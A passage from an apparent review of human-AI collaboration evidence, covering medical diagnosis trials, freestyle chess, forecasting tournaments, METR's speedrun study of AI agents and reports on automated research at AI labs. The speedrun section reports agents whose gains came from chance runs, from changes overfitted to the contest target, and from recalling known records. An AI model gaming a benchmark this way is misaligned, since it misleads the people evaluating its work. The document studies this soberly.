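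Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they made the double-counting error that Amin and colleagues modelled, treating those predictions as independent of their own information. For example, a doctor and the AI might both start from even odds and arrive at an 80 per cent chance of pneumonia from the same shadow on an X-ray. A doctor who counts the shadow twice will raise the estimate to 94 per cent, when it should stay at 80.

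Although the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. People would still have a role, but it would be to handle some cases entirely by themselves.

Radiologists can also give AI too much weight. Margondai and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI system gave wrong suggestions. More experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell.

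*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known trial with a language model. In late 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from.

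Physicians' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so physicians who had access to it gained only 2 of a possible 18 points. The interval for the effect of access ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The estimate of GPT-4's advantage over physicians without it is also imprecise, with an interval of 2 to 30 points.

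The comparison favours GPT-4 in some ways. The researchers refined their instructions over several attempts before running GPT-4 alone, while the physicians had to write their own. Physicians had also selected and summarised the cases, so GPT-4 did not have to interview a patient or decide what to examine. It was therefore not fully autonomous, and Goh and colleagues warn against using the result to justify diagnosis without a physician. The scoring may also have helped GPT-4, since most points were for written reasoning, which a language model can produce quickly and completely.

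None of this explains why the physicians gained so little from a tool that could produce much better answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts. Physicians may also have held on to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial did not test any of these explanations. More than half of the physicians had never used a language model or used one less than once a month. The more frequent users scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than similar physicians without it, but there were so few of them that the difference could easily be due to chance.

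Inexperience is becoming a less convincing explanation, though it is still a possible one. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of treatment decisions, 24 per cent of the 92 physicians already used GPT at least weekly, compared with 16 per cent in the earlier trial.

### Longer use and redesigned work

How people use an unfamiliar tool in the first hour is a poor guide to how they will use it after a year. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as their hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the tool reported, but by the second year they rejected 12 per cent.

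The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, with no change in the time taken to reach a diagnosis or in patient deaths. This suggests the hospitals could use the tool without obvious harm. But rejections may have fallen either because the radiologists learned that the tool was usually right or because they checked it less carefully. Agreement with the AI does not establish that a diagnosis was accurate, and deaths are too rough a measure to reveal most errors. The study also has no results for the tool alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on it.

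Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the tool flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. An average for "radiologists with AI" therefore combines people who use the same system in very different ways.

Long use of AI might also change what people can do without it. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of experienced doctors performing colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4 per cent before. Only 19 doctors took part, and the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, so this is weak evidence of lost skill. But if the effect is real, experiments that last an hour will overestimate what a person can contribute to a team in the long run.

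Experiments in ordinary workplaces often don't test AI working alone. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) had 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble spend a day developing solutions to real product problems. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. People working alone with AI produced solutions as good as those of pairs without it.

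Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI mainly improved the quality of the ideas, while human judgement remained useful for choosing among them. This division of labour might produce synergy. However, the experiment did not test the AI generating and choosing ideas by itself, and the AI might have done as well without the people.

Most studies have also simply added an AI system to the way people already work, but a few researchers have tried to design the collaboration itself. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial prompted by physicians' poor results with GPT-4. Clinicians used a custom version of the model with built-in instructions for collaborating on a diagnosis. This tests a more relevant kind of team than a physician with an ordinary chatbot. A full test of synergy would also compare such a team with the same AI working alone with equally careful instructions, and would last long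 enough for the clinicians to learn where the AI fails.

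## How long teams kept their advantage in chess and forecasting

Chess can show how long a team's advantage lasts as the machine improves, which a one-day experiment cannot. People, chess programs (*engines*) and teams of the two competed for prize money while engines went from beating the world champion to playing almost without error. Forecasting is a second case, but its record is shorter because AI systems matched the best forecasters only in 2026.

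### Advanced Chess and the first freestyle tournament

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov then proposed Advanced Chess, in which each player consults a computer during the game. He played Veselin Topalov under these rules in León, Spain, in 1998. The Internet Chess Club (2025) describes the match as an attempt to prove that a person guiding a computer is stronger than either alone. The match could not have proved this, because both players had computers and no computer played alone.

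The first PAL/CSS freestyle tournament, held online in June 2005, was a better test because anyone could enter with any combination of people and machines. Two versions of Hydra, a chess computer with special hardware and up to 32 processors, were eliminated before the quarter-finals (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). When four entrants remained, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. Four days later, two American amateurs rated 1685 and about 1400 won the tournament (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). Grandmasters are usually rated around 2500.

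*AI in Chess* (2026) quotes Kasparov's explanation that a weak player with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong player with a machine and a worse process. This is partly right, but the winners also knew a great deal about openings and engines that their ratings didn't measure. They describe how they worked in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (Stephen and Cramton, 2005).

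- They used three ordinary computers and compared several engines, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, divided the analysis between them, and then checked the best lines together.
- They prepared openings for each opponent. In the decisive game against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, they chose a line that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games, including a strong move he had found in a correspondence game.
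- They managed the clock. Dobrov had about 54 of his 60 minutes left when they played that move, while they had gained two minutes. They later used the extra time to study the position, and rejected a move that almost every engine recommended.

They also tried to exploit the *horizon effect*. An engine examines positions only to a limited depth, so it can miss a danger just beyond that depth. A person who suspects the danger can play the moves out on the board and let the engine search again from there.

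The tournament did not run the same engines on the same computers without Stephen and Cramton, so its results cannot isolate what they added.

### When engines alone caught up

Within two years, an engine playing alone had won the open stage of one of these tournaments. The winner in June 2007, Mission Control, was the engine Rybka running on 32 processors. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reported that about half of the 112 entrants let an engine play by itself, as did roughly half of the ten finalists. Nickel also reported that an engine player had shared first place in the open stage a year earlier.

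Mission Control finished only sixth in the final. According to *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007), it lost in the first round to a team that had prepared a rare move in a well-known opening. The move took Rybka out of its "book", the store of prepared openings that an engine plays without searching. Rybka kept playing quickly when it needed a long search, and by the time its search found the danger, its position was lost. Another team tried the same opening in round seven, but Mission Control played a different move and drew.

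Teams took the first three places in the final, but this was not a clear victory for them. Rybka's own author led the winning team, and the entrant who tied for second and placed fourth let his engine play seven of his nine games.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared the quality of the moves instead of the results. It used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 and 849 by computers playing each other in the same years. Of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choice of move, 85 came from freestyle. However, the average error was slightly larger in freestyle than in the computer games. Neither result isolates the human contribution, because the freestyle group includes the entrants who let an engine choose every move, and many of the computer games allowed more time.

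The best direct comparison is the Freestyle Battle of 2014, a tournament for 30 invited players who could decide before each round whether to play as a team or let an engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the results of all 96 games between teams and lone engines in the first 18 of the 29 rounds.

| Engine playing alone | Games | Team won | Draw | Engine won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
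| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 |
| Cryptic (private engine on very fast computers) | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| Houdini | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 |

The teams scored 53.5 points to 42.5. They moved first, a significant advantage, in 54 of the 96 games. If they had moved first in exactly half the games, their score would have been about 54 per cent, a lead worth roughly 30 Elo points. Grace estimated that chess programs gained 50 Elo points a year over the long run, so a team using a year-old engine would probably have lost its advantage.

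Even this small lead is uncertain. If teams and engines had been equally strong, the decisive games would have split at least as unevenly as 24 to 13 about one time in ten. The teams had no lead against Cryptic. Nickel directed the tournament and had promoted this form of chess for years, but he reported these results plainly and did not claim that people were indispensable.

His account suggests that most of the remaining advantage came from openings. The teams won 20 games with White, but with Black they won only four and lost nine. A team could also compare engines, choose between moves that an engine rated equally, and spend longer on critical positions. But operating the programs took time and people made mistakes, while a lone engine could keep calculating during its opponent's turn.

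In one 2014 game, a player trusted engines that rated the position as a draw, and so missed a winning queen move. In later tests on a single computer, Stockfish found the move in three minutes, Rybka in five and Komodo in about seven, while Houdini took 80 minutes to rate it even slightly above the alternatives. A player who compared several engines therefore had a real chance of finding moves that one engine would have missed.

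That chance had almost disappeared by the Ultimate Challenge of 2017. In the forum discussion *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Ozymandias calculated every entrant's results up to round 20, separating games played by teams from those played by lone engines. The two best engine players each had 11.5 points from 20 games, and the best teams had 11. Together, the teams scored 209.5 points in 425 games, or 49 per cent. These scores don't show that people made engines worse, because the tournament's pairing system tends to push scores towards 50 per cent and some of the weakest entrants played as teams.

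The entrants disagreed about whether people still contributed anything. In the discussion *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias thought teams were still slightly stronger but called the gap "negligible". Jef Kaan said there that he had improved on Stockfish by using his own openings and choosing aggressive moves. Ozymandias replied that Kaan's two wins owed much to his opponents' poor opening moves. OtherVoices passed on a message from Patrik Schoupal, one of the most successful freestyle players, who wrote that nobody could suggest anything the engines hadn't already found.

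So teams kept their advantage in chess until at least 2014, if their small lead that year was real, but it was of little practical use by 2017. Those dates are 17 and 20 years after Deep Blue's victory, and 9 and 12 years after the first freestyle tournament. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) attributes to the writer Gwern Branwen the claim that no useful human-machine combination will last more than ten years, because people will soon be only a liability. Chess fits this claim only if the count starts with the first freestyle tournament in 2005.

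### What a high rate of draws hides

Chess is probably a draw if neither side makes serious mistakes. As engines came closer to making none, fewer freestyle games had a winner.

| Tournament | Games drawn |
|---|---|
| Open stages before 2008 | about 50% |
| Open stage, April 2008 | 55% |
| Final, June 2007 | 62% |
| Freestyle Battle, 2014 | about 67% |
| Ultimate Challenge, 2017 | 89% |

The figures for the open stages come from ChessBase. The series measures engine strength imperfectly, because evenly matched invited players draw more often than the mixed field of an open tournament. Still, the rise to 89 per cent is large enough to matter, especially since the 2017 event was also open to weaker players.

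Draws make it hard to measure how much people contribute. Suppose a team wins twice as many games as it loses against the same engine playing alone. It would take about 35 decisive games to show that a split this large was unlikely to be chance. Teams and lone engines would have to play about 90 games to produce that many at the 2014 rate of decisive games, and about 320 at the 2017 rate. The team's score would also fall from roughly 56 to 52 per cent, even with the same share of decisive games won.

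A person may therefore still understand some positions better than the engine without winning any more games, because the engine already plays well enough to draw. In 2017 Thomas Zipproth, who built opening books for engines, still saw engines as weak in very closed positions, some endgames and "fortresses", where the side with fewer pieces can't be broken down. But these positions came up too rarely to matter much. He suggested making everyone start from risky openings, which would reduce draws and give a fairer test of whether people can still help.

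People should matter longest in correspondence chess, since players have days to think about each move and may use engines. Large winning margins were once possible. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, and that the article's author won a North American event in 1996 with nine more. By 2017 Kaan, an active correspondence player, was complaining that correspondence chess had the same "draw problem" as freestyle.

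A commenter on *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a question on the forum LessWrong, wrote that they do, by finding errors in published openings and steering opponents into them, though this takes a lot of time. Someone might plausibly still win this way, but the commenter does not compare a team with an engine given the same number of days. Some wins against engines also come from the engine's poor set-up. mbabigian, in *Centaur vs Unassisted Engine*, reported winning many drawn endgames against engines that lacked "tablebases", which store perfect play for positions with few pieces. Installing the tables removes that advantage without any improvement to the engine itself.

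### Forecasting in 2025 and 2026

In forecasting tournaments, entrants estimate the probability of events such as an election result or a new law, and are scored once the outcome is known. Until recently the best human forecasters were well ahead of AI systems. Metaculus (2026), which runs such tournaments, reported in February that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI. It projected that AI systems could pass its wider community of forecasters by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027.

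Progress may have been faster than that. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably matched skilled forecasters on ForecastBench, its continually updated set of questions. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

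A high finish in one tournament is weak evidence of skill, because luck affects the rankings when hundreds of people and programs compete. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, likewise treats the recent cups as "exhibition results" rather than strict head-to-head tests. The parity finding is better evidence, but it means only that the difference was too small to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters is therefore in doubt, but not yet refuted.

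Developers' profits are harder to interpret. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, although his company's system did not reach the top five in the cup. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats such reports as believable and as a sign that AI has overtaken people. But traders who make a fortune are far more likely to attract attention than those who lose their stake, and a trader can profit from speed or bold bets as well as from accurate forecasts.

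The results also provide little evidence about human-machine teams. Telling the Future notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis, so the people who came third and fourth may have been human-machine teams themselves, using unknown tools. None of these results compares an AI forecaster working alone with the same AI supervised by a good forecaster. A direct test would let forecasters revise the AI's probabilities before the outcome is known, then score both the original and revised probabilities.

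Averaging a person's forecast with an AI system's may not help much. If the two were equally accurate and their errors had the correlation of 0.96 that Byun and Wilder found for future events, averaging would reduce the squared error by only 2 per cent. Some of that error is unavoidable, so the reduction may still be a useful share of the error that better forecasting could remove.

People may keep an advantage for longer on less familiar kinds of question, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional forecasts about a year earlier. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute expected gradual improvement, but thought that AI was still worse at them than the best human forecasters.

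### What might determine how long an advantage lasts

The histories of chess and forecasting suggest four influences on how long a team can stay ahead.

| | Chess | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed | New questions about a changing world |
| Feedback | At the end of each game | Often after weeks or months |
| Choice between AI systems | People at first, programs later | Programs already do it |
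| Private information | Unpublished opening preparation | Paid data, contacts, local knowledge |

Teams probably lose their advantage sooner when rules are fixed and feedback is fast, because developers can test a change in thousands of games and keep it if it helps. Zipproth said that by about the start of 2016 he could find a defence to any troublesome opening by calculating more lines and adding them to his program's book. Opening preparation had won many games for teams in 2014, but engines were increasingly able to load it from a file.

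Developers have partly avoided the delay of waiting for events by testing AI forecasting systems on past ones. They give a system only the information available before an event, ask it to predict the outcome, then change its instructions and try again on the same question. A person can't retry a question this way after learning the outcome. The method works only if the system's training data and sources contain no information from after the event.

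Differences between AI systems help a human-machine team as long as people choose between the systems better than a program would. In chess, choosing between engines was one of the main human jobs. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) notes that engines again differ enough for the choice to matter, but that a program now makes that choice. Some forecasting companies have skipped the stage where people choose, and have models from several developers investigate parts of a question and debate the answer.

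Private information seems the most promising source of a lasting advantage for people, but AI systems can be given it too. The British company Mantic gives its system data from behind paywalls. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic, a language few of its competitors are likely to know. FutureSearch still employs an expert human forecaster, Tom Liptay, although one of its founders told Hürriyet Daily News that Liptay expects AI to surpass him (*Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*). A forecaster who hears something in confidence has a better chance of remaining useful, at least until someone gives the AI system the same information.

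Two cases are too few to show how much each of these influences matters. Chess combines fixed rules, fast feedback and a board both sides can see, so its history doesn't show which of the three did most to end the teams' advantage. In forecasting, the period comparable to the years after Deep Blue has just begun, and nobody knows how long it will last. Both fields also have clear scores, which is why their records are so good and perhaps why machines improved at them so quickly.

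## People, AI agents and mixed teams in algorithm research

Research on algorithms can also have a clear score, such as the computing time needed to reach a fixed result. AI *agents*, systems that write and run code over many steps towards a goal, now find improvements to algorithms that people have worked on for years. How long people remain useful in this research depends partly on whether agents keep finding improvements.

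### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple, while an AI agent is like a short robot that picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the low ones.

Let *b* be the share of apples low enough for the agent, *h* and *a* the money spent on people and on agents, and *p* and *q* the rates at which people and agents find the apples within their reach. Then

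apples left = *b* × *e*^(−*ph* − *qa*) + (1 − *b*) × *e*^(−*ph*)

The part that starts with *b* counts the low apples, which people and agents both pick. The rest counts the high apples, which only people pick.

With another dollar, agents pick *q* times the number of low apples left, and people pick *p* times the number of all apples left. The budget should therefore go to agents as long as low apples make up more than *p*/*q* of what remains. Once the low share has fallen to *p*/*q*, the rest of the budget should go to people. They pick high and low apples in proportion to how many are left, so the low share stays at that level.

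Suppose 40 per cent of the apples are low. For each $1,000 spent, a person finds about 5 per cent of all the remaining apples, and an agent finds about 39 per cent of the remaining low ones. These invented figures correspond to *b* = 0.4, *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.5, with spending in thousands of dollars. With these values, the best plan is to spend the first $3,600 on the agent and everything after that on people.

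| Budget | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by people alone | Picked with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| $4,000 | 35% | 18% | 35% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 39% | 52% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 63% | 71% |
| $40,000 | 40% | 86% | 89% |

With a small budget, the agent should work alone because people add nothing. With a larger budget, dividing the work between people and the agent does better than either could alone, but the agent saves only a fixed amount. It gets as far for $3,600 as people would for about $8,100, so using it saves $4,500 whether the project costs $10,000 or $1 million.

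The agent and the people pick the same number of apples at a budget of about $10,100, so they would look equally good in a test with that budget. With another $10,100, people would pick a further 24 per cent of the apples, while the agent would pick about 0.2 per cent. The result also depends on who worked on the algorithm before. Earlier human work removes high and low apples in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the budget at which the two are equal. Earlier work by agents does change it, and if agents have already spent their $3,600, a new agent of the same kind has no advantage over people at any budget.

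In the model, AI progress jumps each time developers release a more capable agent, then returns to its old pace. That differs from the models of research automation described earlier, in which better AI speeds up all research or replaces researchers altogether. One jump could still lead to another if the improvements an agent finds help make the next agent more capable. This process could sustain itself only if there were enough improvements just beyond each agent's reach. Cunningham and Shetty present this version of the model only as a proof of concept.

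Some evidence supports the basic pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve his training program nanochat for about two days in early 2026. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, which cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed these changes, but he did not consider them novel research. Cunningham and Shetty cite several tests in which agents made code much faster without inventing new algorithms. In one, an agent made a program 142 times as fast by replacing plain Python code with calls to a standard library.

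Their estimate of the agents' reach varies from about a week of professional work in one place to about a month in another. The model also leaves out ways agents could stay useful for longer. A person's discovery may bring new improvements within an agent's reach, and people may work faster with an agent's help even on problems it can't solve alone.

### What a 1 per cent gain costs people

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants must reach a fixed loss on a fixed collection of text using eight Nvidia H100 chips, but may change the rest of the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. One of these records introduced the optimiser Muon, which reduced training time by 21 per cent.

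In July 2026 METR used the contest to compare the resources that human and agent research needed. Two leading contributors described six of their records in detail. They had spent 5 to 40 hours on each record and about 142 hours in all, mostly on ideas that failed. The combined gain was 9.8 per cent, or roughly 14 hours of work for each 1 per cent.

METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates for the six records were too low, so METR raised all of them by 58 per cent. The result was about 16 hours for each 1 per cent, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

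This price seems to have stayed roughly constant while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the Jones model, that would mean β is about zero, which implies no diminishing returns. METR found this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

That doubt is reasonable. Training speed only doubled over the period. With a β of 0.2, the value Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips, the work needed for each 1 per cent gain would have risen by only about 15 per cent. A rise that small could easily go undetected with estimates this rough. For one record, for example, the contributor remembered 40 hours of work, while the language model's estimate was about 7.

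The price of each 1 per cent improvement rose over the contest as a whole. The first 18 or so records cost only about $200 per 1 per cent, because contributors mostly borrowed techniques that others had already worked out. Later contributors had to invent more of their own, and by the language model's estimates an invented change took about eight times as much work per 1 per cent as a borrowed one. The price rose by a large amount once, when there were fewer ideas left to borrow, and then followed no clear trend for more than a year.

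The figure of $2,500 probably understates the cost. It leaves out the work of researchers whose papers inspired some of the records, and the roughly 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas in general. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for individual records.

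### Six agents in the speedrun

METR then gave six AI models the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and asked them to improve on it. Each worked alone for up to five days with 32 chips and a computing budget of up to $10,000. METR measured each agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and people make equal progress. In the apple-picking example, the expenditure horizon is $10,100.

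Chance makes an agent's progress look better than it is. The same program takes slightly more or less time on each run, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will keep some that ran fast only by chance. METR therefore took every version that appeared to be an improvement and ran it at least 40 more times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which gave them a horizon of $0.

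The other four models made real gains, with horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, cutting training time by about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1 per cent. These gains are about as large as one or two typical human contributions. But each agent had up to $10,000 to spend. People need $2,500 for each 1 per cent, so they would have gained about 4 per cent with $10,000.

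The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work, as METR showed by trying others.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

The $14,400 figure is more than the agent could spend, so it also relies on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more if it had continued past its budget. The size of the gains is a more robust result than the horizons because it doesn't depend on wages.

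The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because it includes their computing costs but not those of the human contributors. Experiments, many of them probably wasteful, accounted for between 70 and 90 per cent of most agents' spending. The two contributors had used only about $3,000 to $4,000 of computation each across all their records. METR expects a better set-up to make the agents much cheaper but not to greatly increase the total speed-up they found, because their progress had already slowed sharply. The latest models' results kept improving as spending grew into the thousands of dollars, though each further gain cost far more than the last.

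The maintainer of the speedrun also reviewed the two best agents' changes. He would have accepted about 70 per cent of their ideas, but these produced only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. His favourite was GPT-5.5's reorganisation of how training text reaches the chips, which the agent found by studying the timings in its own logs. He rejected changes that worked only because they were fitted closely to the contest's target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the required loss. Most of the other changes were adjustments to settings, which he thought would be less useful for other models.

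An agent could also do well by remembering later records from its training data. In earlier runs, which METR started from a November 2024 record, one model wrote that it would apply known improvements from the contest. None of the models in the final runs showed knowledge of records set after March 2026, so their gains were probably real discoveries. However, the starting program already contained at least one improvement made by AI, which would have left less for the new agents to find if the apple-picking model is right.

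The speedrun study compares people alone with agents alone, so it does not measure mixed teams. METR drew a curve for people assisted by agents, which rises above the other two, but labelled it as an illustration without real data. METR reasons that people who choose well when to use AI should do at least as well as either people or agents alone, but it acknowledges that assistance can make people perform worse, as one of its own trials found.

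### Software developers with and without AI

METR ran that trial in early 2025, with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, it decided at random whether the developer could use AI, which usually meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent.

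A follow-up that METR reported in February 2026 used newer tools and suggested that AI saved time instead. Tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI among developers from the original trial, and 4 per cent less among new recruits. Both results are also consistent with no effect. METR did not trust either estimate, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the follow-up understated the benefit.

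The 19 per cent slowdown is therefore a poor guide to what AI does for developers now. It is still good evidence that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, which matters because most later figures are people's own estimates. The survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold gain at Anthropic was the median estimate of 130 members of its research teams in March 2026, who compared their output when using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the claim plausible but says the true gain was probably somewhat lower.

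Developers in the trial thought tasks took 0.8 times as long when they really took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the later estimates were wrong by the same factor, a reported gain of 4 times would really be about 2.7, and a reported gain of 1.4 would be a slight loss. The error may not be the same with different tools and people, but because an error this large is possible, a self-reported gain of 1.4 times is weak evidence of a real gain.

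Company records show larger changes that are even harder to interpret. Anthropic says its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company accepts that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 corrections that greatly reduced one type of error, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

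All of these comparisons are between people with AI and people without it. They measure how AI affects people's performance, but not whether a developer with an agent does better than the agent alone.

### What people still do in AI laboratories

Reports from AI companies give some idea of how people and agents divide the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) claims that the company has an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people.

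The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That is about half a researcher's pay for an eight-hour day at the $150 an hour METR assumed for the speedrun. The top tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day.

Agents still needed a lot of help with longer tasks. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure excludes failures and tasks whose outcome was unclear. It also counts small suggestions as well as essential corrections, so some of these tasks might have succeeded without help. But an agent that succeeds only because someone redirected it is working as part of a team, even if it does most of the work.

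OpenAI found that high-level planning made up very little of what its agents wrote. People set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up a project. Agents had taken over other jobs that people used to do for each other. Several teams that held regular sessions to help colleagues with failing experiments reported lower attendance, and one stopped holding them.

OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. This may be partly because they had more chips, and progress doesn't necessarily speed up in proportion to the number of experiments.

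Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September 2026, estimates that Claude leads 26 per cent of the research and development work. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj explains the most relevant levels in *AI is now building AI*.

| Level | What it means | Share of Anthropic's work, August 2026 |
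|---|---|---|
| AI collaborates, or higher | AI does at least large parts of the work, under close human direction at the lowest of these levels | more than 90% |
| AI leads | AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| Fully autonomous | AI works with no person involved | none in any measured area |

On these figures, almost all of the work is teamwork, including the 26 per cent that Claude leads. That share has risen from less than 1 per cent in February because people's role within the team has changed.

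The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, describes how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated each kind was.

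Using Claude to rate Claude is an obvious weakness, though a steady bias would not by itself explain such a steep rise since February. A more basic limitation is that the index measures the amount of work, not its importance. If the few tasks that people still control determine what all the others achieve, a figure of 26 per cent, or even 90, could overstate how much of the research depends on AI.

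Outsiders can check very little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy information that companies choose to release. The companies also differ in what they count, so their reports don't show whether agents are further ahead at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Choosing the next step

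Anthropic has compared Claude with its researchers at deciding what to try next, one of the jobs people mostly still do. It took real sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher and Claude worked on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic showed various Claude models each session up to a certain point and asked them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, judged whether each proposal was better than what the researcher had done.

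In this test, mentioned earlier, Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025. However, Anthropic had deliberately chosen 129 moments at which the researcher was about to go off course. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already good, the models' proposals won only about 20 per cent of the time.

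So the 64 per cent doesn't mean that Claude makes better research decisions than people overall. If Mythos Preview scored 64 per cent on the bad moments and 20 per cent on the good ones, it would beat the researchers overall only if more than about two-thirds of their decisions were bad. Anthropic does not report how often its researchers make bad decisions, and it presents the test mainly as a way to compare models over time. For that purpose, the rise from 51 to 64 per cent is a sign of improvement, provided the judge does not simply prefer the style of newer models.

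The two sets of results suggest that a team could gain from Claude's advice, and would do best to take it only when its researchers are about to make a mistake. But the experimenters could identify those moments only because they had seen how the sessions ended, which a researcher in the middle of a project cannot do. Anthropic did not test whether its researchers can tell good suggestions from bad ones at the time.

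Claude is far stronger when someone else has set the goal and how to score it. Anthropic tests each new model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

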